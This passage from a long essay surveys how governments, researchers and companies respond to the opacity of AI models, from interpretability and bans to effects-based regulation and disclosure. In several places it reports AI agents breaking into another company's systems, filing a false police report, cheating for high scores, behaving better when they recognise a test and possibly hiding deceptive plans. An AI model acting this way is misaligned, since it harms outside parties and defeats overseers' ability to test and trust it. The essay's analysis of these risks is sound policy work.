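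He asked companies and universities to devote more people and money to interpretability, and governments to encourage the research with light rules. He opposed a legal duty to scan models because the methods were too new for anyone to say what the law should require. Instead, he wanted the law to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which of them behaved responsibly. A similar proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is now before Congress. According to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, it would make state-level requirements federal, including published safety frameworks and reports on models and incidents.

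He also asked for export controls to keep advanced chips from China. He argued that democracies with a lead of one or two years could spend part of it on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Without a lead, he thought, competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible. Others object to any restriction on who may have AI, arguing that such restrictions concentrate power.

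By Amodei's own dates, export controls would not have given researchers enough time. If a reliable scan took five to ten years from April 2025, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035, at least three years after the systems he expected in 2026 or 2027. The one- or two-year lead from export controls would cover only part of that gap. Amodei could answer that interpretability is not all or nothing, because each advance reveals more faults. Developers would still be building the most powerful systems with a partial scan, and deception is the kind of fault that a partial scan might miss.

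This may be why a slowdown is now debated more. In 2025 Amodei was "quite skeptical" that companies would slow down even within democratic countries, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. By September 2026 he had published an essay about "pacing the frontier". But a joint slowdown also has legal problems. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit that accuses the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate one.

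### The US AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, has a section on the same premise. Insurance Journal's *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) quotes the plan's statement that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". According to the plan, even specialists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This makes a system hard to predict, and so makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence, national security "or other applications where lives are at stake".

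As a remedy, the plan proposes a research programme led by DARPA, the US military's research agency, on interpretability, ways to control AI systems and the systems' resistance to attack. It would also give these topics priority in the national strategy for AI research and have government agencies and universities organise events at which academics test AI systems for weaknesses. LawAI, a legal research group, welcomed all three measures.

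Amodei sees ignorance of how AI systems work as a reason to worry about building more powerful ones, while the Action Plan treats it mainly as an obstacle to using them. The plan's concern is not new. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites a 2021 warning by the bipartisan National Security Commission on AI that systems that seem unreliable or unpredictable will "stall out", because leaders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them.

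If this is right, customers will provide some of the pressure to understand AI. An army has good reason to refuse a targeting system that might fire on its own soldiers. Amodei likewise expects that banks and other buyers who need explanations will pay for them. But this pressure works best when the buyer suffers from the system's mistakes. A company has much less reason to investigate a model that is useful to its customers and dangerous to everyone else. The plan does not make understanding a condition for building or releasing a model. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary from AEI, a free-market think tank, mostly welcomed the plan but listed interpretability among the plan's gaps.

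### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, go furthest. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that nobody should use anything like present methods or understanding to build a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at almost every mental task.

Yudkowsky and Soares also start from the observation that developers grow models rather than design them. Training rewards behaviour, but a model may end up pursuing something else that happened to produce the right behaviour during training. They compare this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. It did so by giving them a taste for sweetness, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what natural selection favoured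 would have had little chance of predicting sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have similarly unpredictable aims and to pursue them with great skill. In their view, most such aims would lead it to use the Earth's energy and matter in ways that leave no room for people.

Amodei would presumably answer that a good enough scan could find such aims in time for developers to correct them. Yudkowsky had argued against relying on this in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Developers who discover that a model plans to deceive them do not learn from this how to build one that won't. If they train it until the warning sign disappears, they may have removed the plan or only hidden it. Amodei's restriction on training with the scan guards against this, but it means that the fix has to come from another method. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that the fix has to work the first time.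 A method may work on every model too weak to overpower its developers and then fail on the first that is strong enough, after which nobody can correct the mistake.

They therefore want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. They would require monitoring of large concentrations of AI chips and set the limit very low, for instance at eight of the best chips of 2024.

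Opacity is a good reason to doubt, as they do, that a model's aims match its developer's intentions, but it is not evidence for their other claims, that a superintelligence could defeat all of humanity and that developers would get only one attempt. Someone who expects gradual progress, with smaller failures to learn from along the way, could accept everything they write about training and still prefer Amodei's approach.

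### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. When he announced the bill, Sanders said that the heads of AI companies, by their own admission, only partly understand what they are building and are losing control of it. He called it irresponsible to let them make the technology more advanced.

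*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban both permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

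In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that Sanders' bill would apply to AI systems already in use. The bill covers superintelligence and any system with at least one of six "precursor" characteristics, meaning those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system. The first characteristic listed is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the bill's sponsors stated in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". They also stated that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another characteristic on the list.

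Schlangen appears to be right about the text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, but Schlangen points out that the word "automate" has no such qualification. The main definition is broad too. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that a model that gives such help matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

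Supporters of the bill may not regard this as a mistake. They want to pause advanced development now, and they can point to existing models that have broken into other companies' computers. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the bill reaches too far, but not to the charge that it is unclear. A person who could go to prison for possessing a system should be able to tell whether it is illegal, and the phrase "could lead to" gives little guidance. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Casar has since called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, but somebody would still have to define that term, which the present bill uses once without a definition.

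The bill also fits the argument from ignorance less closely than Sanders's remarks suggest. That argument would support a ban lasting until somebody understands these systems well enough to control them. The sponsors' summary contains no such exception, so a superintelligence would remain illegal even if its makers could explain everything it did. The new agency would also supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities from models, though removing a capability and confirming that it is gone are among the tasks developers least understand how to do.

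Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, which was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won control of both houses that November, so its chances may improve in 2027, although President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

### The lawsuit against five developers

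On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). As of 13 November no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had filed a response.

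Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the other three groups joined, argues that the companies cannot protect the public from frontier systems because these are "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand". Much of its evidence comes from the companies, including Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and a statement in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

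The weakest part of this argument is the inference that incomplete understanding means no protection. The companies can reply that they limit their models' access to other systems, monitor the models, and test them before release, none of which requires full understanding. The plaintiffs' case is stronger when they describe what the companies' agents have already done, such as submitting a false report to the Philadelphia police. The suit may also give companies a reason to issue fewer public warnings, if courts treat those warnings as admissions. That would work against Amodei's plan, which depends on companies disclosing more.

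### Worries inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said one cause is that training by trial and error rewards models for high scores, so more capable models get better at cheating to get them. The other is that the models' written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what they are doing.

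Some of Mills's sources think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to use future frontier models only inside the companies. That would keep them away from malicious users, but it would do little about models that act on their own, and unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

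The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees share these fears or give the test results. Staff who worry about safety may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Still, the sources have seen models that no outsider has, and some of what they describe matches what the companies have published. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it was making heavy internal use of a model it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

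### Economies and brains

The claim that control requires understanding has obvious counterexamples, and Amodei gives some in a footnote. He observes that people understand many systems, and sometimes control them, only "at the level of principles but not in detail". His examples include economies and the development of the human brain.

A central bank can raise interest rates to reduce inflation without knowing why a particular baker put up the price of bread. Employers and courts deal with people every day without being able to read their brains. So control does not always require detailed understanding.

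Control of an economy is loose, however, and central bankers have decades of records to learn from. They also know that their control can fail when people respond to it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Something similar happens when developers train a model to score well on a test and the model learns to get the score without doing the task.

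People are a closer comparison because they can lie. Companies guard against dishonest employees with audits and second signatures, and they can use the same methods on agents. But these methods work partly because most employees fear prison, care about their reputation and could not do much damage alone, and because employees cannot make thousands of copies of themselves. An agent may differ in all these respects, and a second agent that checks its work may run on the same weights and have the same faults.

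The examples of economies and brains therefore show that opacity alone does not make a system uncontrollable, which narrows the argument without defeating it. The argument is strongest for a system that can deceive its overseers and do great harm before they can react, and weak for the hospital's record summaries, because a doctor can compare each summary with the record.

Understanding might also be harder to trust than Amodei's argument assumes. In the essay *Nobody’s Decision*, Heidelberg (2026) argues that people will need AI to control AI, and asks who will then control the controller. For example, Amodei says a model contains so many internal concepts that Anthropic's researchers use another AI system to work out what the concepts mean. If that system made mistakes or was deceptive, the researchers would misunderstand the first model too.

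### Ignorance and predictions of disaster

If nobody can predict what a model will do, it is hard to see how anyone can predict that it will kill everyone. Heidelberg writes that "we do not understand the nature of the danger", and he struggles to see how the models now in wide use would lead to robots burning the streets. He thinks a failure of the digital systems behind trade, electricity and finance is more likely.

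Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the outcome of a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable even though the details are unknowable. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, an amateur cannot predict the moves of the best chess program but can easily predict who will win.

These comparisons are probably weaker than they look. People are confident about the ice because they have a well-tested theory of heat, and about the chess program because it has beaten people many times. There is no such theory or record for superintelligence. The chess example also assumes that the system is playing against humanity, which is much of what Yudkowsky and Soares need to prove. Not knowing how models work is a reason to distrust confident predictions of either disaster or safety.

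But a case for caution does not need a confident prediction. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the ban, thinks that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that this is reason enough not to gamble on it, according to a statement that Fortune quotes. A simple calculation makes the point more exact. Suppose that a disaster with probability p would cause a loss L, and that a safety measure costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. The measure is worth taking if:

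p × r × L > C

If a disaster would cause a loss a thousand times the cost of a measure that halves its risk, the measure is worthwhile whenever the probability of disaster exceeds 0.2 per cent. Someone who puts that probability at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 25 per cent should then both support the measure, even though they disagree about the danger.

The same calculation shows why they may disagree about a ban. Disclosure rules impose little burden, so even a small risk justifies them. A ban on superintelligence could delay cures for diseases, which is also a grave harm. Its effect on the risk is uncertain too. If it moved development to countries with fewer safeguards, r could be close to zero or even negative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued more generally in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict rule of precaution gives no guidance when every option carries risks.

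Uncertainty is a better argument for reversible measures than for permanent ones. Society could not undo human extinction, but it can end a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, even though it cannot recover what it lost during the delay. This resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can correct. This reasoning favours the Sanders and Casar bill's temporary pause over its permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would end once the new agency had its rules and reviews in place, but lifting the ban would take another act of Congress, whatever researchers had learned by then.

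## The case for governing AI by its effects

Societies use many things that nobody can fully explain, and often govern them well. The usual example is medicine, where regulators approve a drug if trials show it is effective, even if nobody knows how it works. Some philosophers and computer scientists would treat AI similarly. They would test what a system does in a particular use, limit it to uses where it has proved reliable, and strengthen the rest of society against its failures and misuse.

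### Drugs without a known mechanism

According to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, a survey of research methods, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a company to know a drug's mechanism of action, the biological interaction through which it produces its effect. Metformin, a treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s, and scientists are still unsure how it works. Some older treatments were even less well understood. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, points out that Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, when the leading theory was that foul-smelling fumes caused such diseases and nobody had discovered viruses.

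Drugs with unclear mechanisms are a minority, though. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the new drugs that American and European regulators approved between 2013 and 2023. The mechanism was unclear for 49 of 583 American approvals (about 8 per cent) and 12 of 424 European ones (about 3 per cent). The European agency did not approve 32 of the FDA's 49, perhaps in many cases because nobody applied, so the gap does not show that the FDA is more willing to approve drugs with unclear mechanisms.

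The figure also depends on how thoroughly people search the literature. *Identifying Mechanism-of-Action Targets for Drugs and Probes* cites reports that 7 per cent of approved drugs have no known primary target, the molecule on which a drug acts, and that up to 18 per cent lack a well-defined mechanism. The researchers used a computer to predict the missing targets, then searched the literature and found that other scientists had already identified most of them. Only 13 FDA-approved drugs still had unknown targets. Even when the target is known, it only partly explains why a patient gets better.

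Knowing a drug's mechanism also helps researchers anticipate side effects, and a company that understands it well may be able to shorten or skip the middle phase of human trials. A company can still sell a drug without understanding how it works, but it may have to do more testing, and US federal regulations (eCFR) require the label of an older prescription drug to say if its mode of action is unknown.

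### Accuracy before explanation

The philosopher Alex John London applied this history to AI in 2019. He contrasted medicine with structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load because people know almost everything that affects the result. Doctors know much less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies people's moods.

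Medical explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although scientists usually have a theory of why each should work. London concludes that careful trials are often better evidence than a plausible explanation, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". If an opaque system detects a disease more accurately than a transparent one, a hospital that insists on the transparent one will miss more cases.

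London argues that hospitals need more than accuracy on average before they trust a system. Regulators, in London's view, should restrict each system to the tasks for which tests have confirmed its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. London also wants developers to test the system on varied data, compare it with existing care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it after release.

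London discusses an opaque model, a neural network that researchers trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London replies that the network's prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, but that using it to decide who needs that care would be a mistake.

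He is right about the prediction, but somebody has to notice the difference before a hospital makes that mistake. The network's accuracy score would not reveal the problem. A trial might, but only after some patients with asthma had gone without intensive care. Reading the model could reveal it before anyone was harmed. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against the charge of lethal prejudice. One reason to agree with them is that a doctor has to decide when to overrule a system, and its accuracy score is little help with an individual patient.

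### Human reasons

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people who demand explanations from machines often hold them to a standard that humans do not meet. A loan officer who gives reasons for turning down an applicant may really have disliked the applicant's clothes, perhaps without realising it. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then search old cases for a justification. The paper cites research suggesting that hostile news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors, despite their efforts to ignore it. The reasons people give can be useful even if they don't accurately describe what went on in their brains.

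Zerilli and colleagues therefore object to a 2018 recommendation by a committee of Britain's House of Lords. The committee said nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Most human judges might not meet that standard. Zerilli and colleagues instead support a right to the kind of explanation that people give one another. A car insurer could tell a customer which factors raised her price, or that she would have paid the lowest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. Neither explanation requires tracing the calculation through the network.

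Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports one possible explanation for the double standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous than that of AI. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable and similar across people. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals, so their hidden processes could produce decisions that no person would make, such as turning the universe into paper clips. Hill's more ordinary example is discrimination. People are prejudiced in predictable ways, but a machine could find new ways to discriminate and to hide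 it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

Hill's argument is the better one for systems that act on their own, though it overstates the case by calling human decisions "safe". It also leaves room for governing by effects, because Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed slowly and that people had watched for a long time. A regulator could then ask for a long record of good behaviour instead of an explanation. Companies that replace their models every few months would struggle to provide such a record.

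Unlike a machine, a person who decides badly may also lose a job or go to prison. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need such threats because they have motives to misbehave, and that nobody can give a machine an incentive to behave badly. This argument was reasonable in 2018 for a program that scored loan applications, but it does not fit frontier models that have learned to cheat for high scores.

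They have a stronger reply to the objection that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They argue that a supreme court or a head of government can do the same, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or an AI makes the decision. They accept a stricter standard for AI where it could be much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

### AI as a normal technology

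The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the case from single decisions to AI as a whole. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society and remained under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI and think controlling it will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their analysis excludes military AI.

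Their first argument is that a model often lacks the information it would need to tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password. The criminal's program might send one request for a summary of the employee's public posts and another for a persuasive email. A marketing department might make the same requests, and their purpose is clear only from the criminal's program, which combines the answers. A developer can make the model refuse all such requests, which would also stop honest users, or let it answer them and fail to stop the criminal.

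Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong where an attack would do damage. For fraudulent email, these defences are spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training. They work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor still see some value in training models to refuse, because it discourages casual offenders.

Their second argument is that organisations do not give important work to unreliable systems. They imagine a robot sent to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paper clips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. As evidence, they cite their review of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether an offender will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical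 methods, and safety was a major reason. They also note that, among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the strongest safety record and led the market, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed.

Another of their examples counts against their approach. Hospitals adopted a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the less intelligible a model is, the harder it is to predict its failures through testing. Opacity therefore weakens the evidence their approach depends on.

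They also admit that market pressure worked badly for social media, where it is hard to show that a company's product caused a particular harm. Their argument about reliability is most convincing where failures, such as car crashes, are obvious and expensive for the company responsible.

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 behaved rather like the thieving robot. They did so in a safety exercise, before anyone had trusted them with important work, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor would expect such a fault to appear. But the exercise harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that early failures do little harm, which may not be true of a system that can act outside its test.

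Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on a person to approve every action, because reviewers soon approve everything without looking. They recommend methods from older branches of engineering, none of which requires anyone to interpret the system's weights. An automatic cut-off can stop a system when it crosses a safety limit, and a fail-safe can return it to a harmless state when it malfunctions. Designers can also limit the system's access to what its task requires, which David C recommends as a defence against prompt injection, and make its actions reversible.

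Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in such methods rests partly on their prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. In particular, they predicted that it would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a model outdid professional canvassers. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because many people are happy to give to charity, as Narayanan and Kapoor had noted about an earlier experiment.

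### Resilience and restriction

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer it to nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on publishing models' weights. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost keeps falling. Limits would also leave society dependent on a few companies. If those companies' weights leaked or their safety training failed, society might have no other defence ready.

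They also reject calculations that multiply the probability of an AI disaster by the harm it would cause. Nobody can base that probability on anything comparable to a car insurer's records of past accidents or a poker player's knowledge of the deck. They favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own expectations proved wrong. Many of their proposals meet this standard, including research on risks, warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents.

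The American writer Derek Thompson accepted their view of AI's economic effects but not of its risks. He thought AI was abnormal because models acquire abilities that even their developers do not foresee, and that this justified extraordinary rules, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say an intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

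- It restricts an activity because of harms that people expect, rather than harms that have happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. The Sanders and Casar bill has much of the first and some of the second, but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. The second feature fits misuse better than agents, because a developer whose own agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to is more directly involved than one whose product is misused by someone else.

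Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of governments that went too far in restricting information. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later dropped those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

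They compare AI with nuclear weapons to show why restricting AI would be harder. A country that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, and that models anyone can download or rent are at most a few months behind the best. They conclude that export controls on chips, which they consider a modest measure, do little to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. If restriction delays that spread by only a few months, they say, the urgent task is to prepare for when it fails.

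Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that preparation works is computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Software companies responded by improving their products and paying people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person can have been free for years, and defenders have gained from them because they know their own systems better than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that AI may give attackers an advantage again. Schools, hospitals and power grids are especially exposed.

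Governments have done little to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor call the American record "underwhelming". They had seen no concrete federal action, even on widely supported measures such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. Building resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a handful of companies. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if governments do not invest in resilience, events may force them into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well.

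This admission weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case more than they acknowledge. They compare the resilience that society could build with the way restrictions would probably turn out, and much of that resilience does not exist. A hospital that cannot afford to repair its computer systems remains vulnerable, even if repair would be the best defence. Temporary restrictions could give it time. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders a head start.

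### Models in trials

A clean test record says less about rare failures than it seems to, even for a drug. If a product fails at random with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a serious failure, the true rate of serious failure could still be about one in a thousand. At that rate, a model that performed a million such tasks a day would fail about a thousand times.

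The calculation also assumes that the product behaves the same way in the trial as it does later. A drug's molecules cannot respond to being in a trial, and some patients receive a placebo to account for their own responses. But some models can recognise a test and may behave better during it, so the calculation may not hold for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They say that developers already test for it, and that advances in AI help to detect it as well as making it possible. Defenders can also examine a model's internals. This advantage depends on how well researchers can interpret those internals, so here Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to Amodei than their general position suggests. The difference is that they would not rely on it alone. Limiting what an agent can access still works if the agent is deceptive, as long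 as it cannot break through the limit.

### Systems without a fixed use

London wants regulators to approve AI systems for particular tasks, as the FDA approves drugs for particular conditions. This could work for a hospital program that summarises patient records, but it is much harder for a chatbot that answers questions about chest pain, tax and divorce. London also wants regulators to discourage untested uses, which would include a large share of what people ask a chatbot.

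Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators should oversee uses of AI rather than models, because the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know every setting in which people will use it. Medical regulators would judge medical products, and aviation regulators would judge aircraft. This works when the people at risk encounter the model through an organisation, such as a hospital, that can test it for their purpose. People who consult a chatbot at home have no such organisation to test it for them.

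Scherer made the drug comparison in 2017 but doubted that anything like the FDA would be practical or effective for AI. Instead, he expected courts to demand more thorough testing of opaque systems. He also warned that the expense of testing would favour the largest technology companies, as it has favoured large drug companies. Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to take this warning seriously, since they regard the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger in itself.

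### Harms that cannot be undone

Governing by effects relies on learning from mistakes, so it is weakest where a single mistake could be catastrophic. An engineered virus, for example, cannot be withdrawn the way a regulator withdraws a drug that injures patients. Even if society recovered, the people who had died would not benefit, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, everyone would die.

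Narayanan and Kapoor answer that resilience includes making such harms less likely. To build a biological weapon, a terrorist needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures also work against terrorists who do not use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own aims the most speculative of the risks they discuss, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. It might also show that the risk is high, and they accept that policymakers should be ready to change course.

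That readiness is hard to combine with one of their proposals. To keep power from concentrating in a few companies, they would cautiously encourage the release of open models, whose weights anyone can download. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Nobody can undo a release once thousands of people have copied the weights, whereas a government can repeal a licensing law that proves unnecessary. If competitors would release something equally capable within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, holding back one model gains only those months, though that may be enough time for a hospital to repair its systems or a DNA company to improve its screening.

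## The case that the missing knowledge is being withheld

Amodei and Narayanan disagree about how much it matters that nobody can explain a model's behaviour, but both attribute this ignorance mainly to the technology itself. Some lawyers and computer scientists think much of it exists because companies choose not to share what they know. A company knows what data it collected, which tests it ran and why it decided to release a model, and it could disclose all of this. If this view is right, governments could learn a good deal about frontier models without waiting for scientific advances.

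### Kroll's argument

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist then at the University of California, Berkeley, rejects the idea that some systems are inscrutable by nature. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that anyone who deploys a system has judged it good enough for some purpose and has a reason for that judgement, even if it is a bad one. Others can ask for the reason and check it, even when nobody can explain a particular output.

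Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its arithmetic. One is to study its design by asking who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The other is to study its results, as the news organisation ProPublica did with COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an arrested person will be arrested again. ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll adds that the gap follows mathematically from different arrest rates combined with somebody's decision, which others can question, that a given score must mean the same risk for everyone.

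Kroll therefore wants policy to make developers record their assumptions, choices and reasons for thinking a system is adequate. Engineers in safety-critical industries already write "assurance cases", documents meant to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. Kroll thinks these are more useful than an explanation of each output, partly because a wrong answer can come with a plausible explanation. He calls it malpractice to deploy a system without adequate grounds.

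In the hospital example, the supplier's records might show how many summaries it checked before the sale, how many left out an allergy, and who decided that the error rate was acceptable. A court deciding whether the supplier was at fault would probably learn more from these records than from the weights. Kroll would also say that the lack of a flight recorder, which Schliesser noted, is a choice. A company can log a model's inputs and outputs and keep the settings needed to repeat the run. Investigators could then see what an agent did, though not why.

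Kroll's argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because he assumes that people build each system for a specific purpose. A hospital can judge whether a chatbot is adequate for its own use, but may know little about how the developer trained and tested the model. Kroll admits that machine-learning systems are generally hard to understand from the inside, but he stretches the word "choice" when he calls this barrier "illusory" because someone chose to use such a system. There may be no transparent program that summarises patient records nearly as well, so the hospital's only other choice might be to do without the tool.

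### Secrecy as a business asset

The law professor Frank Pasquale gave the best-known account of corporate secrecy in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about search engines, credit scoring and finance. He describes how companies learn more and more about everyone else while keeping their own workings secret. They keep information behind locks and passwords, use contracts and trade-secret law to stop people from passing it on, and make what they do release needlessly complex. He calls the result "remediable incomprehensibility" because outsiders cannot understand these companies but the law could change that.

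Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that opacity is a competitive asset for AI companies too, and cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months. That lag is poor evidence that secrecy is valuable, because the companies with closed models may have more money and chips. But a developer that reveals how it trained a model clearly helps its rivals.

Companies also say they keep some things secret for safety. Safety is a good reason not to publish weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. It is a much weaker reason not to say where the training data came from or how much electricity training used.

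### What developers disclose

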